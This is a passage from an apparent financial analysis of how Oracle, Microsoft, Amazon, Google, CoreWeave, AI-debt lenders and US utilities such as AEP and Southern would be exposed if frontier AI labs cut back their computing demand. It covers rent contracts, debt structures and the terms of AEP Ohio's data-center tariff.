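A rough calculation shows why timing matters so much to Oracle. Press reports put the OpenAI contract at 4.5 gigawatts of capacity. At Epoch AI's estimate of $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt, the contract would cost Oracle about $38 billion a year. If OpenAI paid $60 billion a year in rent, Oracle would have about $22 billion left before overheads.

Suppose OpenAI decides that it needs only half:

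- If it decides before Oracle builds the second half, Oracle gives up about $11 billion a year. It also avoids spending roughly $99 billion on servers and buildings, at Epoch AI's $44 billion per gigawatt.
- If it decides after Oracle has built everything, Oracle collects $30 billion a year against costs of $38 billion. It loses about $8 billion a year, or slightly less because idle machines use little electricity.

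On these numbers, Oracle needs tenants for about 64% of the finished capacity to cover its costs. An $8 billion loss would equal nearly half of its fiscal 2026 profit. Oracle would probably survive that, since its operating profit in the August quarter was 4.7 times its interest bill. But it would have to repay or refinance $125 billion of debt with much less income than its lenders had expected.

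OpenAI may owe Oracle the full rent whether or not it uses the machines, but it has not published the terms. A minimum payment would protect Oracle if OpenAI chose to pause, but not if OpenAI ran out of money.

### Giving the machines to someone else

The losses above assume that the unwanted half stays empty. According to Rallies, Oracle's management says it has more than 700 AI customers and can reassign AI capacity between them within hours.

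The technical part of this claim is plausible. Oracle has to erase one customer's data, check the machines and give another customer access, which cloud companies do every day. Finding a customer who will pay enough for the machines takes much longer.

In 2026 Oracle had no trouble finding such customers. Its AI chips were 97.9% utilized in the August quarter, according to AlphaSense's *Oracle Corp Earnings*. Every chip whose contract expired that quarter went back to the same customer or to a new one at 20% above the original price, and most of those chips were at least four years old, 龙 reports. Computer hardware normally loses value quickly, so higher prices for old chips are strong evidence of a shortage. They also make it more believable that the equipment will have a long working life.

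Microsoft declined to renew a contract to rent AI machines from Oracle and had been switching the capacity off in the preceding months, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg in November. The machines used older Nvidia chips and no longer met Microsoft's specifications, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Winding Down Oracle Deal to Rent AI Cloud Capacity* (2026). *消息称微软不再续签甲骨文 AI 算力租赁协议* (杨, 2026) reports that Microsoft had rented them in 2023 to run the AI version of its search engine, Bing. Neither company has disclosed what the contract was worth.

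Oracle replied that demand remained strong, even for earlier chips, and pointed to its 20% premium. Both accounts can be true, since a four-year-old chip that is useless to one customer may still be useful to another. Oracle may already have rented Microsoft's machines to someone else, but its overall figures do not show whether it has. Oracle's shares fell by nearly 3% on the day and Microsoft's hardly moved, according to Reuters' *Microsoft is winding down Oracle deal to rent AI cloud capacity* (2026).

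Microsoft's exit from its agreement to rent computing capacity from Oracle is worrying for Oracle mainly because Microsoft is one of only a handful of companies big enough to take over a large part of OpenAI's capacity. Microsoft has promised over $80 billion to outside cloud companies, including CoreWeave, Nscale and Nebius, but 杨 reports that some of its senior managers dislike the cost and the delays. It has already pulled out of some projects it considered risky and is debating whether to sign more contracts with outside providers. It will probably keep its newer agreements, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft выходит из соглашения с Oracle по аренде вычислительных мощностей* (2026).

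Oracle's experience so far also involves much smaller amounts of computing. In the August quarter it delivered 850 megawatts of AI capacity, its fastest pace yet and 73% of what it delivered in the whole previous fiscal year. The OpenAI contract is almost four times that full-year total. If Oracle's 700 AI customers had to replace $60 billion of annual rent, each would have to pay an extra $86 million a year on average. Most surely couldn't, so the capacity would have to go to another frontier lab or a company like Meta.

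That could work if OpenAI alone cut back. Anthropic needs more computing power every year and would probably welcome a finished campus full of recent chips. In October, Oracle also announced that it would add Google's TPUs, which Anthropic already uses, to the hardware it offers, according to クラウド Watch's *「Oracle AI World 2026」2日目、OpenAI連携の「Oracle AI Workspace」発表やOCIへのGoogle TPU導入を明らかに* (2026).

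If all the frontier labs cut back together, Oracle's ability to switch customers in hours would be worth very little, because its rivals would also have empty machines to fill and prices would fall. Goldman Sachs has warned that data-center occupancy will peak in late 2026 even without a deliberate slowdown, Rallies reports. Oracle's 20% premium reflects a shortage, so it is almost no help in predicting what old chips would sell for in a glut.

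### Why Microsoft can afford to lose OpenAI's business

Microsoft now gets a larger share of its revenue from OpenAI than Oracle did in fiscal 2026. OpenAI brought in $10 billion in the September quarter, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue and more than either Xbox or search advertising, according to Bishop's *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (2026). In the fiscal year to June, Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI was $24.1 billion, including revenue-sharing payments. OpenAI still owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of that year, equal to about a quarter of that revenue, according to Prior's *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (2026).

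But Microsoft could lose all of this and remain very profitable. Its operating profit in the September quarter was $45.9 billion. If OpenAI's $10 billion disappeared and Microsoft saved nothing on costs, it would still have made $35.9 billion, more than five times Oracle's operating profit in its latest quarter.

Microsoft also pays for construction from its own income. Its operations brought in $58 billion of cash in the quarter, and it had $18.6 billion left after capital spending, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*. It therefore spent about $39 billion on buildings, servers and other equipment. It returned $10.2 billion to shareholders, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). Oracle, by contrast, was selling new shares at about the same time.

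Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was worth about $135 billion when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. It added $207 million to Microsoft's profit in the September quarter, after reducing it by $3.1 billion a year earlier. If the stake lost half its October 2025 value, the paper loss would be slightly smaller than two quarters of Microsoft's profit.

The dependence looks much greater within Microsoft's AI business. OpenAI provides around 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue, according to an analysis described in Corden's *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI may also account for up to 30% of the $33.2 billion in quarterly revenue at Azure, the cloud platform on which investors base much of Microsoft's value. In January 2026, Microsoft's market value fell by $357 billion in a day after it disclosed OpenAI's share of its backlog and slightly slower growth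 at Azure. A slowdown that Microsoft could easily absorb might still cause large losses for its shareholders and for executives paid in shares.

Microsoft is trying to reduce this dependence by selling more of its own AI products. The number of customers who pay for its Copilot assistant based on usage grew by more than 75% in the September quarter (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). Copilot runs partly on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but Microsoft could keep selling it with existing models if the labs paused training.

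Microsoft also chose not to take all of OpenAI's business. Until October 2025 it had the right of first refusal when OpenAI needed more computing, so it could have had at least some of the business that went to Oracle. That month its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he did not want a long-term business in which all the demand was for one kind of service. CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings* reports that he also said he felt better each time Microsoft turned such work down. Nadella wanted data centers that many different customers could use. This slows growth but makes the space much easier to fill when one customer leaves.

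### Amazon and Google

Amazon is both an investor in and a cloud supplier to Anthropic and OpenAI. It had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024. In April 2026 it agreed to invest up to $25 billion more, and Anthropic promised to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, $35 billion of it conditional, and OpenAI added $100 billion to an earlier $38 billion contract with Amazon. If one lab paused and its customers moved to the other, Amazon would own part of the lab that gained them and probably supply its computing.

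Google has invested only in Anthropic. Court documents in early 2025 showed that it owned about 14% of the company, with no voting rights. In April 2026 it agreed to invest $10 billion more, and another $30 billion if Anthropic meets performance targets.

Amazon and Google both have very large businesses that don't depend on frontier labs. Amazon's shops, advertising and subscriptions brought in $588 billion in 2025. Google brought in $344 billion outside its cloud business, mostly from advertising. It would still be one of the most profitable companies in the world if it lost all its income from Anthropic.

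Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips, the TPU and Trainium. These chips cost them less than Nvidia's because they don't pay Nvidia's 75% gross margin, so they lose less when a machine sits idle. Google can also use idle TPUs for Search, YouTube and its Gemini models. Amazon has fewer AI products that need so much computing, but it can use some of its idle machines for its shops and warehouses or rent them to its many smaller cloud customers.

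Amazon has less spare cash than its revenue suggests. It had only $11.2 billion left after capital spending in 2025, down from $38.2 billion the year before, and then planned to spend about $200 billion in 2026. Both Amazon and Google have sold large bond issues to help pay for their data centers, but neither needs the labs' rent to pay the interest on its existing debt, and both can cut their orders for the following year if demand weakens. A slowdown would leave them with too many data centers and lower profits for a few years, but it wouldn't threaten either company.

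### Selling computing to a competitor

Google sells computing to Anthropic and also competes with it through Gemini. These interests can conflict when a lab considers slowing down.

Suppose a business spends a dollar on Anthropic's models. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about 48 cents per dollar of revenue on computing. If Google supplied half of that, it would collect 24 cents, plus some benefit from owning part of Anthropic. If the same customer switched to Gemini, Google would collect the whole dollar. Google has to run the machines in both cases, so it is better off serving the customer directly than supplying Anthropic, as long as it has enough chips to serve both.

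A pause at Anthropic alone might therefore be good for Google. Anthropic would still owe its minimum payments, some of its customers would try Gemini, and Google might get back scarce TPUs for its own research. But Google's stake in Anthropic would lose some value, and if the pause lasted, Google might also lose a large customer. An agreed limit that also bound Google DeepMind would be much less attractive, because Google would lose cloud growth without gaining ground on its competitors.

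Microsoft's position is similar but weaker. It can use OpenAI's models in its own products until 2032, it also sells Anthropic's, and since October 2025 it has been free to pursue the most advanced AI on its own. Its own models are not among the strongest, so a limit that held back only the leading labs would give it time to catch up while it kept selling the models they had already released. But it depends more on OpenAI's payments for computing than Google does on Anthropic's, and a long pause at OpenAI would leave it looking for other customers for many expensive machines.

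Oracle has no frontier model, so it can't win customers from a lab that pauses. It can only hope that another lab will rent the machines.

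## Specialist AI clouds and data-center lenders

Specialist AI clouds, often called neoclouds, have no other business like Oracle's databases or Google's advertising to pay their debts when their chips sit idle, so their lenders take on more of the risk. CoreWeave, one of the largest, had $46.9 billion of debt at the end of September 2026, about three and a half times the revenue it expects for the year.

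### How CoreWeave borrows

CoreWeave often finds the customer first and the money second. A typical loan works like this:

1. A customer agrees to rent a certain number of chips for several years, and to pay whether or not it uses them.
2. CoreWeave sets up a separate company to hold that contract.
3. Lenders promise the separate company a fixed sum, and it draws the money in pieces as it buys the chips.
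4. The chips go into a data center, which CoreWeave usually rents from a developer.
5. The customer pays its rent to the separate company, which covers running costs, then pays interest and repays part of the loan. CoreWeave gets whatever is left.

As with the loan for Anthropic's TPUs, the lenders can take the chips if the customer stops paying, and they also have a claim on the contract. Funds run by Blackstone and Magnetar led an early $2.3 billion loan of this kind in 2023. The investors in a later $7.5 billion loan included Blackstone, Magnetar, the investment firm Carlyle, and CDPQ, which manages Canadian pension money (Schmedders, 2026, *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*).

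The separate company keeps the chips and the rent out of reach of CoreWeave's other creditors, but it does much less to protect CoreWeave. About $41.6 billion of the debt is "recourse", according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*. This means that lenders can pursue CoreWeave itself for anything the chips and the rent don't cover.

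This kind of loan is safest when the contract lasts as long as the debt. Schmedders found one CoreWeave loan that runs about 24 months longer than the average customer contract behind it. Suppose a lender makes a five-year loan at 7%, with equal annual payments, against a three-year contract. When the contract ends, the borrower still owes 44% of the principal, and repayment depends on finding another customer for three-year-old chips.

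### CoreWeave's customers and its interest bill

CoreWeave's backlog rose from about $104 billion in June 2026 to $132.5 billion in September, almost three times its debt. But the backlog includes a lot of computing that CoreWeave can't yet deliver, because it has contracts for over 4.6 gigawatts of power and only about 1.7 gigawatts are running.

One customer provided 30% of CoreWeave's revenue in the September quarter and another provided 24%, according to the filing that Sean (2026) analyzes in *Customer Concentration, Explained*. A year earlier, a single customer had provided 67%. CoreWeave identifies its big customers only by letters and can reassign the letters between quarters, so the filing doesn't show whether the largest customer of 2025 has shrunk. Schmedders reports that Microsoft provided about two-thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025.

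OpenAI had also signed contracts with CoreWeave worth up to $22.4 billion by September 2025, equal to about 17% of CoreWeave's current backlog, and it may have signed more since. CoreWeave therefore seems to depend at least as much on big technology companies as on the labs directly. Microsoft and Anthropic account for about 85% of the contracts of Nscale, a smaller British rival, according to *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic can leave its $45 billion deal with Nscale if a large site in West Virginia falls behind schedule. In August, Nscale had about 25,000 advanced chips online out of nearly 500,000 planned.

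CoreWeave's chips are in use, but the company doesn't yet earn enough to cover the interest on its debt. It paid $846 million in interest in the September quarter, while its operating profit was $207 million. It lost $709 million overall, according to *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026). It expects to pay at least $1.05 billion in interest in the following quarter.

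CoreWeave's customers have started to help finance it by paying in advance. They prepaid $2.1 billion during the quarter, more than all the cash its operations brought in, and CoreWeave expects about $9 billion more over the next three months. CoreWeave pays an average of 7.9% interest on its debt but none on these prepayments, though any discounts it gave to get them would be a cost. Like the customers that pay Oracle in advance, these customers are lending to their supplier and would lose money if it failed before delivering.

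Like Oracle, CoreWeave leases data centers for 15 years or more and rents out the computing for shorter periods, according to a New York Times article summarized by Parekh. Some investors compare it with WeWork, the office company that signed long leases, rented out desks by the month and went bankrupt in 2023. CoreWeave rejects the comparison, and its customers do sign for much longer than WeWork's did. Nvidia has also promised to buy capacity that CoreWeave can't sell. But the research firm Gartner predicts that more than 80% of specialist AI clouds will stop operating independently by 2030. That would not necessarily hurt lenders, since a company that buys a weaker one usually takes on its debts.

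### Who holds the debt

CoreWeave is a small part of the AI debt market. Borrowers worldwide sold about $466 billion of AI-related debt in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $216 billion in all of 2025, according to Morgan Stanley figures reported by 高 in *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车”*. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX borrowed about $254 billion of the 2026 total. Goldman Sachs uses a different definition and counts $489 billion and $322 billion for the same periods.

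Banks often lend first, while a site is still under construction. About 20 of them lent $18 billion for Project Jupiter, a New Mexico data center that Oracle has agreed to rent as part of its work for OpenAI. The French bank Société Générale led a $7.1 billion loan for the first OpenAI and Oracle site, and JPMorgan and Japan's MUFG led $38 billion of loans for two others, according to 董's *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了*. The banks that arrange these loans earn a fee and generally plan to sell most of the debt to other lenders. They can lose money if nobody wants to buy it.

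Bonds spread the risk more widely. Pimco, one of the world's largest bond investors, bought about $18 billion of the debt behind a single Meta data-center site. Its clients include pension funds and ordinary savers. In August 2026, Fidelity's Convertible Securities Fund held CoreWeave bonds with a face value of about $40 million, or just over 1.6% of its portfolio. If those bonds became worthless, a saver with $10,000 in the fund would lose about $160.

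Private-credit firms such as Apollo and Blackstone get some of their money from insurers. Apollo owns Athene, an American insurer that sells annuities, contracts that pay people an income in retirement. A retired teacher's annuity could therefore depend in a small way on whether an AI lab pays its rent. The insurer normally has to pay the annuity whatever happens to its investments, so its shareholders lose money before its customers do. These risks are much harder for outsiders to see than those of public bonds, because private loans rarely trade and the lenders often estimate the loans' value themselves.

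### Who would lose if Meta left Hyperion

Hyperion is a data center that Meta is building in Louisiana. Meta owns 20% of the venture behind it, and funds managed by Blue Owl own 80%. Beignet, a company created for the project, raised roughly $27 billion of debt. This is about 90% of the project's value, according to work by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that Schmedders cites. On that estimate, the owners have about $3 billion at stake, compared with the lenders' $27 billion.

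Meta's rent repays the debt. The leases can run until 2049, but Meta can leave every four years. If it does, the venture sells the data center, and Meta has to make up the difference if the price falls below an agreed minimum.

Suppose Meta leaves when the venture still owes $25 billion. The table uses invented prices to show who would lose money:

| Sale price | Agreed minimum | Meta pays | Owners get | Lenders lose |
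|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | $25 billion | nothing | $5 billion | nothing |
| $15 billion | $25 billion | $10 billion | nothing | nothing |
| $15 billion | $20 billion | $5 billion | nothing | $5 billion |
| $15 billion | $25 billion | nothing, because it is bankrupt | nothing | $10 billion |

The lenders are relying much more on Meta than on the building. Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that the project has only $1.12 of cash available for each $1 of debt payments, so if a new tenant paid 11% less, almost no cash would be left after those payments. When the rating agency S&P changed its outlook on Meta to negative, it did the same for Beignet and for the company that financed another Meta site in Texas. An investor who bought both sets of bonds to spread the risk would therefore face much the same risk from each, even though the two sites are in different states and have different owners.

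The same promise from OpenAI would be worth much less, so lenders to its sites want Oracle or Nvidia to stand behind the rent.

In September 2026 Oracle sent the developer of the New Mexico site a force majeure notice, which reserves the right to delay payments because of events outside Oracle's control. The project had run into trouble with permits and power. Peck (2026), in *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight*, explains that the notice did not cancel the lease, and Oracle said the project was on schedule. 董 reports that people familiar with the loan told The Information that Oracle would owe the rent even if the site never got power.

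Lenders were nervous even though the project's tenant had not missed a payment. Traders quoted the loan at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar that month (吳, 2026, *AI債務市場急凍*), and banks including Santander struggled to sell their shares of it. If the lenders had sold the whole $18 billion loan at 90 cents, they would have lost $1.8 billion.

### The credit tightening of autumn 2026

Worldwide sales of AI-related debt fell from $113 billion in June 2026 to $23 billion in September. In *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects*, Mills (2026) credits these figures to the Financial Times. They match those in the Morgan Stanley report that 高 describes.

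The 80% fall in three months is less alarming than it sounds because it started from June, the busiest month of the year. Monthly volume averaged about $52 billion over the first nine months, and even September's $23 billion exceeded the 2025 monthly average. No company sold an investment-grade AI bond (one that rating agencies consider fairly safe) in the United States in September. But SoftBank, a much riskier borrower and one of OpenAI's biggest backers, sold about $10 billion of high-yield bonds that month. If lenders had simply become more cautious, SoftBank should have had more trouble borrowing than Amazon or Google.

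Morgan Stanley considers September's slowdown in borrowing temporary. It attributes the slowdown to the rush to borrow earlier in the year, the difficulty of getting permits and power, and a sharp rise in interest rates. The bank earns fees from arranging this sort of debt, so it has a reason to be optimistic, but the details of the September sales support its view.

Prices and terms are better evidence that lenders had become more cautious. All four high-yield data-center bonds issued between July and late September sold below face value, compared with only three of the previous ten. CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner that is developing a data center for Meta, had to offer 7.875% interest and accept 98.5 cents on the dollar. A year earlier, Meta's involvement alone would probably have reassured buyers. Société Générale, MUFG and Sumitomo Mitsui reportedly all became choosier about data-center loans,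 and JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, confirmed that his bank was tightening credit.

Investors bid eagerly for bonds from banks and industrial companies but were cautious about those from AI-related companies, according to Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026). Blakeley reports in *The AI boom is running out of credit* (2026) that yields on the safest data-center bonds rose from below 5% at the start of the year to nearly 7% in November. Part of that increase came from higher interest rates on government debt.

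CoreWeave fared worse than most. In October the yield on one of its unsecured bonds, which have no claim on particular chips or contracts, rose above 15%. A bond's interest payments are normally fixed, so its yield rises when its price falls. For example, a five-year bond that pays $9 a year on $100 yields 15% if its price drops to about $80. The higher yield doesn't mean that CoreWeave pays more on money it has already borrowed, but the company would have to offer something like 15% to sell a similar new bond.

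*The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) cites an October 15 Bloomberg report that the price of insurance against a CoreWeave default implied odds of over 60% that the company would default within five years. Such odds usually overstate the danger, because sellers of insurance charge more than their expected losses to make a profit. They are still remarkable for a company whose chief executive says it is "largely sold out through 2027" (Thoelcke, 2026, *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*). Investors apparently doubted that CoreWeave could finish its sites and refinance its debts, or that the shortage of computing power would last.

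The tightening made borrowing more expensive but didn't stop it. People in the market quoted by 董 said that no large deal had collapsed for lack of buyers as of around the end of September. The market had evidently reopened by early December, when, according to Schmedders, new debt sales were large enough to push bond prices down.

### One billion dollars at 7% and at 15%

In November CoreWeave said that it did not intend to sell more unsecured bonds at current yields through 2027. It was instead planning a loan of at least $4 billion backed by customer contracts, and early talks pointed to a rate of 7 to 7.5%, according to a Bloomberg report that Dina cites. Backing from a creditworthy customer's contract could therefore let CoreWeave borrow at about half the rate of its unsecured bonds.

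Rike and Buchanan cite a comparison of the two rates by Chris Zeoli, who writes the newsletter *Data Gravity*. Interest on $1 billion is $70 million a year at 7% and $150 million at 15%. A data center built with that $1 billion that earned $120 million a year after running costs would return 12%. After interest, its owner would keep $50 million a year at 7% but lose $30 million a year at 15%, even if the data center were full of paying customers.

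Borrowers also have to repay the $1 billion itself. With equal annual payments over five years, principal and interest come to about $244 million a year at 7% and $298 million at 15%, so a borrower at 15% pays 22% more each year for the same chips.

A 15% rate therefore makes it very hard to build first and look for customers later. Companies that already have a contract with a highly rated tenant can carry on. Others have to wait, sell shares, ask customers to pay early or find a guarantor. If rates stayed this high, construction would slow even though nobody had decided to slow AI down.

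### Central banks' concerns

The European Central Bank warned in November that AI debt is tying different parts of the financial system together. If confidence in the boom weakened, several kinds of investment could lose value at once and investors could pull back, which would make new projects harder to finance. Schmedders stresses that this could happen without a default. If a big customer cut its spending plans, that could lower the value of shares, bonds and private loans that had looked unrelated.

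Kevin Warsh, who chairs the US Federal Reserve, said in September that the volume of technology bonds was crowding out other borrowing and was one reason US government bond yields had risen, 董 reports. If he is right, people who have nothing to do with AI are already paying for some of the buildout through more expensive loans.

A fall in the value of AI debt would probably do less damage than the mortgage crisis of 2008. Morgan Stanley calculates that the strongest cloud companies hold $1.32 of cash for every $1 of debt, and their typical credit rating is AA-, which is very high. They could stop building for a year and still pay their lenders. Weaker borrowers could not do this, and their debt is often held by private funds, where losses may take a long time to show up.

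Opponents of a deliberate slowdown could also cite these warnings. If a cut in planned spending can set off a credit crisis, a government that wants to cap AI development has to consider the effect on pension funds as well as AI companies. But the same reasoning also supports acting early, before the debt doubles again.

### What lenders want

Lenders gain very little from faster progress in AI. Someone who lends $1 billion at 7% receives $70 million a year however good the data center's tenant makes its next model. With government bonds paying about 5%, the lender earns only $20 million a year for taking the risk. If the borrower defaults and the lender recovers 60% of the money, the loss is $400 million, or twenty years of that extra income. A shareholder in OpenAI might reasonably accept a gamble that a lender to its landlord would hate, because the shareholder profits more if OpenAI does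 well.

Lenders seem to want steady, predictable borrowing by companies that can pay. Credit strategists complain that AI companies give too little warning of how much they will borrow over several years, according to *AI bond deluge tests credit market’s appetite* (Baird-Remba, 2026). Blakeley reports that the heads of one large credit fund told their investors the technology industry may have become too complacent about its access to "unlimited debt capital".

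Slower data-center construction could help some lenders. CoreWeave's older chips rented for 30 to 50% more in the September quarter than in the previous one because customers couldn't find enough computing. A lender with a claim on working chips benefits from that shortage, which every new data center eases. But a lender to a half-finished site usually gets repaid only if someone completes the building and switches on the power. CoreWeave's lenders have both interests, because the company has working chips to rent out but must finish much more capacity before it can collect most of its backlog.

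Lenders can also disagree about the same building. Oracle reserved the right to withhold rent on a site in New Mexico, which was bad news for the banks that had financed it. But Johnathan Owen, who manages bonds at TwentyFour Asset Management, told Peck that a company shouldn't pay rent on a project that doesn't exist yet. Peck suggests that bond investors should take some comfort from a cloud company's ability to back out of a project, since the company keeps the cash it would otherwise have spent.

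The firms that arrange loans and manage private-credit funds have more to gain from rapid building. They earn fees on the amount they lend and collect them long before anyone knows whether the borrower will repay. Apollo and Blackstone are among Nvidia's partners in its plan to raise more than $500 billion for AI computing. Among financiers, these firms would be the most likely to argue publicly against a slowdown.

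Bondholders can protect themselves more easily, by selling. By late October Pimco had sold about half of its debt from Hyperion and from an Oracle data center, at a profit. An investor who can sell that quickly has little reason to spend years lobbying for faster AI development. The banks that couldn't find buyers for the New Mexico loan have a stronger reason to lobby, though mainly for that one project.

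## Utilities, power producers, equipment makers and construction workers

A power company that builds a gas plant for a data center usually keeps it for thirty or forty years and has to get somebody to pay for it, whereas a bondholder who loses confidence in AI can sell their bonds.

Regulated utilities have local monopolies, and state commissions decide how much they can charge. Independent power producers own plants and sell the electricity at market prices or under private contracts. Equipment makers sell turbines, transformers and other machinery to both.

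| Company | Business | Planned spending | Demand under contract | Share traceable to a frontier lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Electric Power (AEP) | regulated utilities in 11 states | $100 billion over five years | 84 gigawatts | at least 12% (OpenAI) |
| Southern Company | regulated utilities in Georgia, Alabama and Mississippi | $85–100 billion over five years | 17 gigawatts | at least 19% (OpenAI) |
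| SB Energy's Ohio project | independent power plant and data center | $33 billion for the power plant | about 10 gigawatts | all (OpenAI) |
| GE Vernova | turbines and grid equipment | no comparable figure | 122 gigawatts of gas turbines | not disclosed |

AEP's contracts grew by 22% in the autumn of 2026, mainly because of one 10.4-gigawatt campus (Howland, 2026, *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending*). SB Energy is building this Ohio campus for OpenAI, so it appears in two rows of the table. OpenAI also plans a data center near Savannah that needs 3.2 of Southern's 17 gigawatts (Swartz, 2026, *Southern Company's data center pipeline keeps filling up*). Both percentages are minimums, because cloud companies that buy power from these utilities also rent computing to the labs. For example, AEP's Texas utility serves the area around Abilene, where Oracle is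 building for OpenAI.

### How a utility profits from building

A utility usually passes the cost of fuel on to its customers without a markup. It profits mainly from its rate base, the investment on which its regulator lets it earn a return.

Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on a gas plant and power lines for a new data center. Shareholders put up half, and lenders provide the rest at 5% interest. The commission permits a 10% return on the shareholders' half, close to the 9.9% that Entergy, a utility company in the South, requested in Arkansas in February 2026. If the equipment lasts 40 years, the utility collects this much from its customers in the first year:

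- $50 million in profit for shareholders
- $25 million to pay the interest
- $25 million toward the cost of the equipment

The $100 million total leaves out fuel, wages and taxes. The shareholders' income then shrinks by $1.25 million a year as customers pay off the equipment, so a utility has to keep building to increase its profit. New construction was hard to justify in the roughly fifteen years before the AI boom, when Americans' total electricity use barely rose.

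Data centers have quickly increased the demand that AEP is contracted to serve. In February 2026 AEP had contracts for 56 gigawatts of new demand, twice as much as the previous autumn. Data centers, a category in which AEP includes cryptocurrency miners, made up 88% of it, according to T&D World's *AEP Adds 28 GW in Four Months to Load Additions Forecast*. AEP's five-year spending plan was then $72 billion. It had grown to $78 billion by May, WYSU (2026) reported, and it reached $100 billion in October.

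A utility normally earns no return on electricity it buys from an independent producer, so the two can easily end up competing to supply the same data center. Southern's utilities in Georgia and Alabama are asking for bids to supply more power. If they end up building the plants themselves, Southern's plan could rise from $85 billion to $100 billion, its chief financial officer said in November (Swartz (2026), in *Georgia PSC changes loom as Southern posts strong earnings*). Under the assumptions in the example above, the extra $15 billion would earn shareholders about $750 million a year, though the real figure would differ, partly because the plan includes Southern's other businesses.

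Most of this income is still to come. Southern earned $2 billion in the September quarter, up from $1.7 billion a year earlier, and its electricity sales to data centers grew by about half. But hot weather added more to its earnings per share (15 cents) than growth in sales to all its customers (11 cents), according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Southern Company Q3 2026 Earnings Beat* (2026).

### Who pays if the data center stays empty

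Suppose the utility in the example builds everything and the data center never opens. If the utility can't sell the electricity elsewhere, somebody still has to cover the $100 million a year.

The data center's owner pays if its contract says so and it has the money. Otherwise the commission has to decide whether the utility's other customers or its shareholders pay. If the commission leaves the plant in the rate base, the shareholders keep their $50 million and the other customers' bills go up. If 2 million households covered half of the $100 million, each would pay an extra $25 a year, or about $2 a month. If the commission decides that the utility was careless to build the plant, it can remove the plant from the rate base. The shareholders then lose their $50 million, and the utility still owes its lenders.

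One empty $1 billion project would cost each household in the example about $2 a month, and $1 billion is only 1% of AEP's plan. Ten such projects would cost each household about $21 a month, roughly half of the $43 that six rate increases added to monthly Georgia Power bills in recent years. Those increases made customers angry enough to vote out two commissioners.

Customers sometimes pay for power plants that never run. In South Carolina, two utilities abandoned two half-built nuclear reactors in 2017 after spending about $9 billion, and their customers have been paying part of the cost since.

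Meta's Louisiana campus, which the Hyperion bonds finance, could raise the same problem. Utility Dive reported in 2025 that regulators had approved three gas plants there with a combined capacity of about 2.2 gigawatts. Gas plants last for decades, much longer than Meta is bound to stay. Meta's agreement with Entergy, which is building the plants, is separate from its building leases, so how well Entergy's other customers are protected depends on the terms of that agreement.

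A data center that does open can make everyone else's electricity cheaper. A grid costs almost the same to maintain whether or not a new customer joins, so a data center that pays its own costs plus a share of the existing ones leaves less for others to pay. Georgia Power froze its rates and then slightly lowered bills while it was signing up data centers, and Southern's chief executive, Chris Womack, has suggested that more contracts could allow further relief. But AEP has asked to raise household bills alongside its data-center growth, WYSU reports. Womack has also signed a White House pledge to protect households from data-center costs. A binding price schedule protects them better than this pledge, which Swartz describes as symbolic.

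### AEP Ohio's minimum charge

In July 2025, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO, 2025) ordered AEP's Ohio utility to create a data center tariff, which is an approved list of prices and conditions. It applies to new or expanded sites above 25 megawatts, according to JD Supra's *Regulating the Surge*.

The largest of these customers must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, up from 65% under the old rules, according to the law firm Vorys. A data center that reserves 1,000 megawatts but uses only 300 therefore pays for 850. AEP says smaller sites get more flexibility.

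The contract lasts up to twelve years. During the first four, while the data center is still filling up, its payments are based on a share of its reserved capacity that rises from 50% to 90%, according to Data Center Frontier's *Ohio Sets New Precedent*. After eight years, the owner can leave by giving three years' notice or paying three years' charges. The owner must put up extra collateral unless it has a credit rating of at least A- and cash worth more than ten times the collateral.

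These rules make it much more expensive to reserve power for a data center that might never be built, but they don't cover the whole life of the equipment. AEP Ohio mainly delivers electricity that other companies generate, so suppose the $1 billion in the earlier example is spent entirely on power lines and substations that last 40 years. After twelve years, customers have paid off 30% of that and $700 million remains. If the data center then closes and nobody replaces it, AEP Ohio has to recover the $700 million from its other customers or from its shareholders.

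Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed the settlement that created the tariff. Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) claims that their alternative would have moved more of the cost onto households. The Counsel represents the state's residential customers and was a party to the dispute, but AEP Ohio and the commission's staff took the same side. AEP Ohio also had a financial interest in the settlement, because a larger minimum payment makes its income safer. AEP Ohio and the four technology companies all profit from new data centers, but they disagreed over who should bear the loss if demand disappeared.

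The commission found that data centers bring "systematic, data center industry-wide risks" that other customers do not, in a passage quoted by EPRI, a research institute for the power industry. A utility can usually absorb the loss of one steel mill, but if the market for AI computing weakens, dozens of data centers could need less power in the same year, and the utility would have great difficulty replacing all the lost demand.

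Other utilities have sought longer or fuller commitments. Dominion proposed 14-year contracts in Virginia. In October 2026 AEP agreed with Amazon and the reactor developer X-energy to pursue a 960-megawatt nuclear plant in Indiana. Amazon's contract will cover the cost of building and running the plant if the project goes ahead, according to *AEP signs 960-MW Indiana nuclear pact with Amazon, X-energy* (Walton, 2026). Amazon can make that promise credibly, but OpenAI probably could not, since it needed Nvidia to guarantee part of its rent.

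### Independent producers

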